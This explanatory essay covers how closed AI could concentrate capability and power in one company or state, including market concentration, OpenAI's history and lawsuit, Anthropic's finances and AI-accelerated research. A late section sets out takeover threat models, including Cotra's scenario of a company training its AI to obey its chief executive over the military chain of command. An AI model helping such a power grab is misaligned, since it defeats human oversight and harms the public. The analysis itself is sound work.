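# Closed AI and the concentration of capability in one company or one state

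## What closed AI is and what can be concentrated

Closed AI is artificial intelligence whose developer keeps the trained system on computers it controls and decides who may use it, for what purpose and at what price. Most of the strongest AI systems are closed, and a small number of companies build them. For more than a decade, researchers and the founders of some of those companies have worried that this could lead to one company or one government having abilities that nobody else can match.

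Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, reportedly told his staff in the week of 13 October 2026 how the race towards superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at practically every task) might end. The Information, a technology news site, reported the talk, citing people familiar with it, and the other reports rely on its account. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, gives the fullest retelling. In one ending, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency audits the most powerful systems before release and monitors the world's use of computing power. In another, the leading laboratories merge into a single organisation, much as European countries pooled their particle physics research at CERN. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In a third, a single developer is the first to build AI that can improve itself,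 pulls ever further ahead economically, and shuts everyone else out.

The winner would be able to "melt everyone else's GPUs", as The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* words it in English. GPUs are the processors that train and run most AI models. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* (2026) takes the phrase to cover any way of cutting rivals off from computing power, not only physical destruction. Altman called this outcome terrible and said he included it for completeness, and he seems to have preferred the inspectorate.

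Altman called the single-company ending the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, but the name fits rather badly. As Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI* explains, Yudkowsky used burning all GPUs as an example of what a responsible actor might have to be able to do to stop reckless ones. In 2023 he called for a halt to frontier development. His example was meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, while in Altman's version a company builds the system and keeps the proceeds. Both would take about the same capability, though, and outsiders might find it hard to tell them apart.

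OpenAI's leadership plans to settle on a position within a year, according to Inc. Russia, and Altman said the company cannot currently risk falling behind its rivals. His remark about rivals is probably a better guide to the near future than the three endings. If every leading company reasons this way, none of them will slow down, whatever its chief executive thinks of the outcome.

Either a merged laboratory or a company that had beaten all its rivals would hold all of the best AI systems, but the two would differ in who could give them orders. Distinguishing such cases requires terms, first for the models and then for what a few actors might hold too much of.

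### Closed, open-weight and unreleased models

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training sets. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose that status without changing, as more capable ones are built.

A *closed*, or proprietary, model is one whose weights the developer does not release. Outsiders can use it only through a website or programming interface, on the developer's terms, if at all. A closed model can have hundreds of millions of users, but none of them can keep using it if the developer cuts off their access. Inc. Russia reported that in June 2026 the US government placed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its model Fable, and that Anthropic then temporarily shut off access to the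 model.

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, study it and train it further, and the developer cannot take it back. People often call such models "open source", a little loosely, since many developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private. The largest models need far more hardware than a household or a small firm owns. Open weights therefore protect users against a developer who withdraws access, but would protect them much less against someone who controlled the chips, the situation Altman described.

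*Internal deployment* is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released to outsiders. Some of this is unavoidable because developers have to test models before releasing them. But a developer can also use a model for its own coding and research for months before releasing it, or never release it. Anyone who ranks companies by their published models will then underestimate the leader by an unknown amount.

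### Sales, capability and power

*Market concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold the sales in a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, here simply the concentration index. To compute it, take each firm's share of sales in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four firms sell all the AI services in a market, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The largest firm here has four times the sales of the smallest but adds sixteen times as much to the index.

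In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, and they presume that a merger in such a market does harm if it raises the index by more than 100 points. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400. A market of five equally strong AI developers would count as highly concentrated even if they competed for every customer, because its index would be 5 × 20² = 2,000. With six equal firms, the index would fall below the threshold, to about 1,667. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have studied whether the costs of the business leave room for even that many.

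The index is calculated only from sales. *Capability concentration*, the degree to which a few actors hold the most capable systems, can change independently of it. If the firm with 10 percent of sales trained a far better model than any the other three have, but did not release it, the index would still be 3,000. The leading firm would account for only 100 of those points, so a competition authority looking at revenue would worry about the wrong company.

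A company can have a nearly total lead in a capability without any share of the market, as DeepMind did on a small scale with the board game Go. In January 2016 it reported in *Nature* that its program AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, including leading commercial ones. DeepMind had no Go program on sale.

AlphaGo also shows that great capability can bring little power, since nobody has to obey the owner of the best Go program. *Power concentration* is the degree to which a few people can impose decisions on everyone else without anyone being able to check them. Capability turns into power through money, weapons, an administration that carries out orders, or customers who can no longer manage without the supplier. Power can also concentrate while the other two measures stay low. For example, six laboratories in one country could have equal sales and equally good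 models, while the government can order any of them to do whatever it wants. A handful of officials would then command all six, even though the market is fairly open and no laboratory leads.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has two terms for the extreme case. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other relevant areas that is large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The older term, *singleton*, from his essay *What is a Singleton?* (2006), means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

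A decisive advantage would allow its holder to form a singleton, but the holder might not do so. Bostrom discusses the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not try to use it to rule other countries. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. It is debatable whether the monopoly was ever decisive in Bostrom's sense, since the United States had so few bombs in the first years. Still, the episode is a reason not to assume that whoever can dominate will. Bostrom thinks the doubts and internal disagreements that restrain human governments might restrain a superintelligent system much less.

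A singleton also need not be a tyranny. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government and a set of effectively enforced global norms, as well as a dictatorship and a single dominant AI. By that standard, an inspectorate that could stop any laboratory anywhere would have some of the properties of a singleton, and so would a merged laboratory with no remaining competitors. People presumably object to the single-company outcome because nobody outside the company could overrule it.

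Both terms set a very high bar. A company can bankrupt all its competitors, or a government can silence all its opponents, without coming near world domination. Evidence that no developer is close to a decisive strategic advantage therefore offers little reassurance about lesser concentrations of power, which may still do great damage.

### How the fear of a single owner produced OpenAI

OpenAI itself grew out of this worry. The evidence is unusually good, because the founders' emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, but it is partisan in places. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, combines the court exhibits with emails that OpenAI selected and published while defending itself.

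On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he described the mission as building the first general AI and using it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He proposed less distributed governance, in which five people (he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) would decide what was good for the world when that was not obvious. What to open-source would remain under discussion.

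OpenAI's founders treated openness as negotiable from the beginning. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces an email of 20 November 2015, sent before OpenAI's public announcement that December, in which Altman planned a bylaw requiring the new nonprofit's board to consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI. Sutskever explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk answered "Yup".

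The feared owner in these messages is first Google and then DeepMind, which Google had bought. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In July 2017 he forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI and called it perhaps another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed and proposed a path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and after that a "Government project", with question marks for the date. The founders kept reaching much the same conclusion, that OpenAI had to become bigger and faster, even as the rival changed from year to year.

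In a memo of 12 July 2017, Sutskever argued that breakthroughs came from models that take seven to ten days to train, so the amount of hardware a laboratory has determines which breakthroughs it can reach. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. Taking 17,500 for Facebook, the concentration index for these three is about 7,400, far above anything in the example of the four firms. This figure is rough because it relies on a competitor's guesses and leaves out every other laboratory. OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep general AI out of one owner's hands, but Sutskever now recommended that the organisation "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a start-up.

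Google's advantage of more than a hundred to one in GPUs neither gave it a lasting lead in AI nor kept OpenAI, a newcomer, out of the field. By December 2024 OpenAI was describing itself as the leading AI research laboratory, a self-assessment that was at least plausible. But OpenAI got in by raising enormous sums of money, and it is unclear how many others could do the same.

In the autumn of 2017, by OpenAI's account, Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive in the company's planned for-profit. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI [artificial general intelligence] dictatorship", and that it made no sense to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had evidently told them that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. Their reply, reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*,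 was that once the company was on track to AGI it would matter much more than any individual, so a threat to leave would no longer restrain whoever ran it. OpenAI refused Musk's terms, and he resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

### The turn to closed models

OpenAI closed its models gradually, for both financial and safety reasons. In early 2017 its leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In March 2019 they set up a company inside the nonprofit, with capped returns for investors, and Microsoft began to invest that year. Also in 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, citing the risk of misuse, and then published the weights. It never published the weights of GPT-3, which it offered from 2020 through a programming interface and licensed exclusively to Microsoft. In the GPT-4 technical report of March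 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two models named gpt-oss, but its most capable systems remained closed.

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had promised him an open-source nonprofit and then turned it into a closed-source business serving Microsoft (Thubron, 2026, *Elon Musk loses OpenAI trial after jury says he waited too long*). OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit permanently and that Musk, who had founded the competing company xAI in 2023, wanted to hold back a rival. Altman testified at the trial that the founders had not believed any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. He also said Musk had suggested that the company could pass to Musk's children when he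 died (Gulf News, 2026, *Statute of limitations*). As a defendant, Altman had a strong reason to give this account, but what he said about the founders' purpose matches the emails of 2015 and 2017.

On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) points out that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, so there is no ruling on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. Despite that headline, Musk had only announced an appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), which follows the case to August 2026, found no formal notice of appeal.

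The remaining claims in the case bear more directly on concentration. Musk and xAI contend that OpenAI and Microsoft restrict competition by limiting OpenAI's investors from backing competitors, by exclusive licensing and by an exclusive supply of computing power. The judge has doubted whether these claims can stand, given what she called "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for further argument instead of dismissing them. In July she also appointed a mediator. Her doubt is reasonable for the market of 2026, but it does not address the possibility Altman raised with his staff, that competition stays fierce until one developer's unreleased system ends it.

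Three claims recur in these disputes: that one developer of closed, highly capable AI could drive out its competitors, that how a society defines its rivals shapes what developers build AI systems to do, and that AI that governments and militaries build or direct could concentrate power further.

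## Economies of scale and the number of developers a market can support

One company could become the only seller of highly capable AI if its competitors ran out of money to keep up, even if nobody destroyed their processors. Economists have a standard account of how costs alone can reduce the number of companies in an industry, and *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) applies it to large general-purpose AI models. The paper's market share figures, from the end of 2023, are out of date. Its argument rests on the costs of building and running a model, and that part has held up better, though not perfectly.

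### Fixed costs and scarce inputs

A developer pays to train a model before it has any customers, and the cost is the same whether a thousand or a billion people later use the model. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and such estimates usually leave out trial runs. By then, spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. Adapting a trained model to one line of work adds a much smaller fixed cost.

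Serving one more customer costs little compared with training a model. Suppose training costs $1 billion a year and serving a customer costs $10 a year. With 10 million customers, the developer's total annual cost is $110 per customer. With 100 million, it is $20. The larger developer could charge $50, make a good profit and drive the smaller one out of business. Economists call this advantage economies of scale.

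The assumption that serving a model costs little is weaker than it was in 2024. A chatbot's answer uses few tokens, the units of text in which developers bill (about three quarters of an English word each). A coding agent, an AI system that works through a programming task in many steps, uses many more because it re-reads the whole conversation at every step. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts this re-reading at 96 to 99 percent of the tokens such agents consume. These costs grow with every customer, and the larger their share of a developer's total costs, the less the developer gains from being large.

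Even a well-funded newcomer may not reach the frontier, because the inputs are scarce. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024. Good public text is running out, and 79 percent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering programs. This favours companies such as Google and Meta, which have large stores of their own data. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but that takes computing power, which is also scarce. Skilled researchers take years to train and prefer to work where there is ample computing power, so a newcomer has to pay them a premium to leave a leading laboratory.

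A general model also brings economies of scope, because the same model can correct a manuscript, look for errors in code and plan a holiday. Its developer can spread the cost of training over all those customers, while a firm that trained a model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from lawyers. In most industries, a company that dominates one market has to start again in the next, but the developer of a general model can serve many markets with the same spending on training.

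### How six developers become one

In the simplest version of the argument, the number of developers a market can support is

N = M / F, rounded down,

where M is what customers pay in a year above the cost of serving them, and F is what one developer must spend in a year to stay at the frontier. Take invented figures: M is $30 billion and F is $5 billion, so six developers can survive. Now let M double every year and F triple.

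| Year | M ($ billion) | F ($ billion) | Developers that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 60 | 15 | 4 |
| 2 | 120 | 45 | 2 |
| 3 | 240 | 135 | 1 |
| 4 | 480 | 405 | 1 |
| 5 | 960 | 1,215 | 0 |

The market grows thirtyfold in five years and still loses all its firms because costs are assumed to grow faster than the market, which shrinks the ratio M / F by a third every year. The starting figures affect only the timing. If M and F both doubled each year, the market would support six developers indefinitely. If M tripled and F doubled, there would be room for nine after one year and thirteen after two. Korinek and Vipra see a growing tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. But they leave open whether the cost of the frontier or the expected profits will rise faster, so they do not predict a monopoly or give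 a date for one.

The last row of the table shows that the assumption cannot hold for long, since no developer can go on spending more than the whole market pays. Developers also choose F themselves. They triple their spending largely because their rivals do, and a sole survivor would have little reason to keep doing so. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that when firms compete by spending on quality, a growing market need not make room for more of them, because their spending grows with it. On that view, the likely outcome is a small and fairly stable group of developers.

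M also depends on how hard developers compete on price. If six developers undercut each other until customers pay only $15 billion above serving costs, three of them have to leave the market. Prices can then recover, which makes re-entry attractive. In the extreme case, called Bertrand competition, two firms with identical products cut their prices to the cost of serving, and neither recovers any of its training costs. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to this.

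The example also assumes that customers want only the best model. Suppose that in year 3 a third of the money, $80 billion, comes from customers who are content with a model some months old, and that such a model costs a tenth as much to develop, $13.5 billion. That revenue could support five trailing developers, alongside one at the frontier. There would again be six firms, but only one would have the best model. Some developers also do not need revenue from AI customers. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models while it earned its money from advertising.

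### Tipping and vertical integration

A market *tips* when a lead in customers helps a firm attract still more, until one or very few firms have nearly all of them. Search engines and social networks tipped after the early 2000s. Many firms entered and competed fiercely at a loss for years. The losses then drove most of them out, and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

Korinek and Vipra find that AI models share only some of the forces behind this concentration. Economies of scale and scope are just as large. Network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join, are much weaker, because ChatGPT works no better for one person when another signs up. Conversations with users do supply training data, so a popular model could improve faster. But this data is not the main source of a model's quality, and Joshua Gans, an economist whose work they cite, has shown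 that a lagging firm can catch up if each additional batch of data helps less than the one before. The remaining force is inertia, since customers tend to stay with the AI company they already use, as they do with their bank.

*Vertical integration* brings several stages of production under one company's control, such as chips, data centres, models and the office programs that use those models. It can benefit customers by removing the separate profit margin at each stage. The danger is foreclosure, in which the owner of one stage refuses to supply rivals or supplies them on worse terms. Google designs its own AI chips and puts its models into its own email and documents. A laboratory without its own chips or office suite depends on companies like Google for chips and for access to office users.

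Anthropic is such a laboratory, and in October 2026 it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Amazon and Google invest in the company, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $44.9 billion to Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, which sells the rival Grok. Anthropic lists its reliance on a few cloud and chip suppliers as a vulnerability.

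Google would gain from cutting off Anthropic's cloud services only if the extra sales of its own Gemini models were worth more than the lost cloud revenue plus the damage to its stake in Anthropic. It has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At present, Google probably gains more by keeping Anthropic supplied. Sharma (2026) objects to the same stakes in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*. Drawing on a January 2025 staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, he argues that trading cloud services for equity ties the most promising developers to the firms they might otherwise displace. Both points can be true, because a large shareholder has less reason either to cut off a rival or to compete hard with it.

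### Turnover, prices, revenues and switching

Developers' leads in language model capability have become shorter, the opposite of what we would expect if the market were tipping towards one developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into an index of language model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, with a median duration of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Korinek and Vipra had to revise their paper for this reason. Their September 2023 draft described one model far ahead of the rest, but fourteen months later 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4.

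The seven weeks refer to how long a model stayed in first place, and a company that replaces its own leading model keeps the lead. The count also excludes unreleased models. Two companies could swap first place 17 times, so rapid turnover is evidence against a monopoly but not against a market of two or three companies.

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen rapidly. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching various scores on six tests over three years and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. In *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka*, Lazarevič reports a later Epoch AI figure of about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, which compounds to roughly 13-fold a year, slower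 but still rapid.

This both weakens and strengthens the fixed-cost argument. A developer cannot keep earning from one great model indefinitely, so nobody can entrench a lead without further investment. But it also makes training a recurring cost rather than a one-time one. Epoch AI finds that frontier models have only a small lead over those that run on a home computer, and similarly concludes that companies have to keep developing better models or excel at something else, such as integration with other software. A developer that misses a year or two of spending drops out, as the example assumes.

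Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of the example's assumption that costs grow faster than the market. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later. Over that year, revenue grew 14-fold while this cost grew less than fourfold, falling from 201 percent of revenue to 55 percent, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports. This is the opposite of the example, in which costs tripled while the market doubled.

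One company's accounts don't describe a whole market. Anthropic may have won some of those customers from rivals, and its computing bill combines the costs of training and serving. A bigger reservation is that Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and it must pay for much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, this is more than $50 billion a year. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the highest it had reported, was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion at a yearly rate. The company needs its revenue to keep growing, though the growth can be much slower than it has been recently.

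Customers can change models with little effort. Woolf, who tests coding agents, describes it as flipping a toggle or editing one line of text. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, argues instead that businesses have built Anthropic's coding tool so deeply into their testing systems and compliance procedures that they would not switch to a better model. The prospectus reports that customers as a group were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even after subtracting the spending lost from those who left or cut back. This is consistent with PitchBook's view but does not prove it, since customers may be unable to leave or may just like the product. Only a rival that is clearly better for some time would show which explanation is right.

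### Personal agents, bundling and a bust

The most developed argument for expecting lock-in concerns personal agents, which buy things, send emails and make bookings for their users. All the large American developers released or relaunched one in 2026. Von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that models are easy to swap, but that an agent learns its user's habits and acts through the user's bank, calendar and email accounts. A replacement would have to learn those habits from scratch and get new permission to use each account. Few people would go through this for a slightly better model, so changes at the top of a capability index might stop affecting sales.

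Owners of existing platforms start with an advantage. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, counts 29 Google products around the Gemini assistant, from Android to Gmail and Maps, and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot. Google can place its agent on a phone before the user has considered another, and it decides how much access a competing agent gets to the mail on that phone. Independent developers would have to keep making agents good enough to overcome these advantages.

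Von Thun and Colville both write for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, so their arguments are not independent. The products were only months old when they wrote, and neither gives figures on how many users switch. Von Thun grants that the market for agents is still competitive. Even if users tend to stay with one agent, the market for models may not tip toward a single developer. The owner of a popular agent can change the underlying model without the user noticing, and would have a strong incentive to make model developers bid against each other.

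A financial crash could also lead to concentration. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like those of the railroads. American railroad companies built far ahead of demand, largely on borrowed money, and many failed after the Panic of 1873. The present investment may be larger relative to the economy. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* cites the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who estimates American spending on data centres at $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That is 3.63 percent of the country's output each year, compared with 2.24 percent for the railroads between 1870 and 1890.

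In an interview in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, compares the $5 trillion of investment expected by 2030 with revenues in the tens of billions. He says he could be wrong if businesses adopt the technology quickly enough, and Anthropic's results since then suggest that some are doing so. Investors have still become nervous. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that in October some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. *Off the Rails* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, reports that by late November Anthropic's newly listed shares had fallen below their issue price and chip stocks were some 40 percent below their June peak.

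Developers' computing contracts would lead to consolidation if revenue fell. A developer that has promised to pay regardless cannot cut its computing bill, so it would need new money when it is hardest to raise. Companies with profits from search, advertising or software can wait and then buy struggling developers. American merger law makes some allowance for taking over a firm that would otherwise fail. There were small precedents even during the boom. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that these firms had realised how few developers the market would support.

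However, the likely buyers are also at risk. Sharma notes that Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and he fears that the failure of one company would spread to the others through such holdings. A bust would also leave behind cheap chips and half-empty data centres, which newcomers could use much as internet companies used the surplus fibre-optic cable left from the crash of 2001.

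### Price wars and new entrants

However, a price war intensified during 2026. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80 percent. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their main models within hours of each other, according to Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026). By Woolf's account, OpenAI charged half the already discounted price of its preceding model, and Anthropic charged a fifth less than before. On 9 November Anthropic cut the price of its strongest general model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's new flagship, released eight days later, at the same price.

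The size of the cuts makes it hard to believe, for now, that the two have settled into a comfortable duopoly and started to follow each other's prices instead of undercutting them, although identical prices could be a sign of that. Lower prices do not necessarily mean lower profits. Anthropic says that its September model takes less computing power to serve, and it had made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the quarter that ended in June. That quarter ended just before the steepest cuts, so its accounts cannot show who is paying for them.

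New developers also keep entering the market. In one week of October 2026, Chinese models took about 48 percent of requests on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among many models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 40.3 percent, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, against $2 and $4 for leading American models. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, and its shares measure requests, not spending. Subtracting OpenAI's and Google's shares from the combined figure leaves Anthropic with about 4 percent, in a year when its revenue was billions of dollars a quarter. In the same month, Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection published models that companies can run on their own servers, and DeepSeek and another Chinese laboratory,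 MiniMax, responded with further price cuts (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*).

Search engines and social networks also went through years of fierce competition before one company came to dominate each market, so the current competition is weak evidence that the market for models is healthy. Price cuts reduce M, the money developers have to pay for their next models. Entrants such as Nvidia, which earns its profits from chips, can afford to push M lower than a company that sells only models. Better evidence against an approaching monopoly is that laboratories have kept reaching the frontier, or nearly reaching it, several years into the race. Musk's xAI reached the top three of a widely used ranking 17 months after it was founded. Only those with billions to spend can do the same, so a market of a few very large developers looks more likely than either a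 monopoly or a crowded market.

### A monopoly of sales is not a monopoly of capability

Even if the attrition left one developer making every sale, others could still have models nearly as good. The fixed-cost argument applies only to developers that depend on revenue from AI customers, and a government can pay for a frontier model out of taxes, as Google can out of advertising. A laboratory that stopped selling would still have its weights. Open-weight models would also remain available, and Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put them only about four months behind the best closed ones.

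Such a monopolist could overcharge its customers and use the profits to pay for more research than anyone else could afford. To be alone at the frontier, it would have to turn that money into progress faster than outsiders could copy that progress or finance their own. Money alone was not enough for Google, which had a huge early lead in GPUs but did not keep OpenAI from reaching the frontier. A developer whose best model did most of the research on the next one might make far more progress with the same money.

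## How AI that speeds up AI research could make a short lead decisive

A company whose AI did most of the research on its next AI might pull away from its rivals without outspending them. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a head start of a few months might then give one company power over governments. Her essay is short and informal, but its argument comes apart into five premises:

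1. The leading AI companies are within a few months of one another in capability.
2. AI will come to speed up AI research enormously.
3. The same few months will then contain far more progress, so the leader's AI will become vastly more capable than any other.
4. Neither human institutions nor rival AI systems will be able to defend against the leader's AI.
5. The company that controls it can then dominate everyone else, including governments.

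Cotra expects rivals to be defenceless because people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Developers already use it to find and patch software flaws that someone else's AI could exploit. If one company's system, such as Claude, were far ahead of every other, people might have to rely on that same system to protect them from it.

She describes two ways the company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would come to depend on it, and train the AI to put the chief executive's orders above the chain of command. Or it could keep the AI to itself (she would require companies to sell any model they use internally) and use it as a huge workforce to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Either would come close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and the second resembles the ending that Altman called terrible. Rose Hadshar,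 a researcher interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a similar scenario in which the executives of one AI company dominate the United States and eventually the world.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. Suppose the companies are months apart, and each of the other four premises has a 70 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. These figures are invented for illustration and do not come from Cotra. An argument that is probably wrong can still describe a serious risk.

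### Three months at ten times the pace

The best score on Epoch AI's index of language model capability has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a three-month lead is about 3.75 points (15 × 3/12). That gap is small enough that Cotra calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable.

Suppose the leader's AI reaches a level at which research goes ten times as fast, or 150 points a year. Over the next three months the leader gains 37.5 points. Its rival, still working at the old pace, gains 3.75 and reaches the level at which the leader's research sped up. The gap has grown from 3.75 points, which few customers would notice, to 37.5, although the rival is still only three months behind. The new gap is almost as large as the 41 points between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

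| Lead | Gap at the present pace | Gap at twice the pace | Gap at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 points | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 months | 3.75 points | 7.5 points | 37.5 points |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 15 points | 75 points |

Nobody has observed the tenfold pace assumed here, and Cotra's essay does not give a multiplier. If research only doubled in speed, a three-month lead would be worth 7.5 points, as much as a six-month lead is worth now. That would be valuable to a company but would hardly let it overpower a state.

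The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at three months. Once the rival reaches the same level, it accelerates too, and the gap stays at 37.5 points for as long as the leader keeps up its pace. If the leader runs into a limit, the rival reaches it three months later, so the leader would have roughly three months to make its advantage more permanent. Leaks would shorten that period, and the leader could lengthen it by using its superior AI to raise money and buy most of the available chips.

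### The strength of the research feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then certainly follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not, even if AI did all the research. Better AI makes improvements easier to find, but researchers usually find the easiest ones first, so the remaining ones are harder.

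Their basic model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. If the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, progress speeds up by itself only when

s + a × c > 1.

Here s is the percentage change in the yearly gain in efficiency when efficiency is 1 percent higher, excluding any help from AI. The second term is AI's contribution, where a is the percentage by which capability rises with 1 percent more efficiency, and c is the percentage by which 1 percent more capability raises the yearly gain. The threshold is 1 because if the yearly gain grows more slowly than efficiency, it becomes a shrinking fraction of efficiency, and growth slows.

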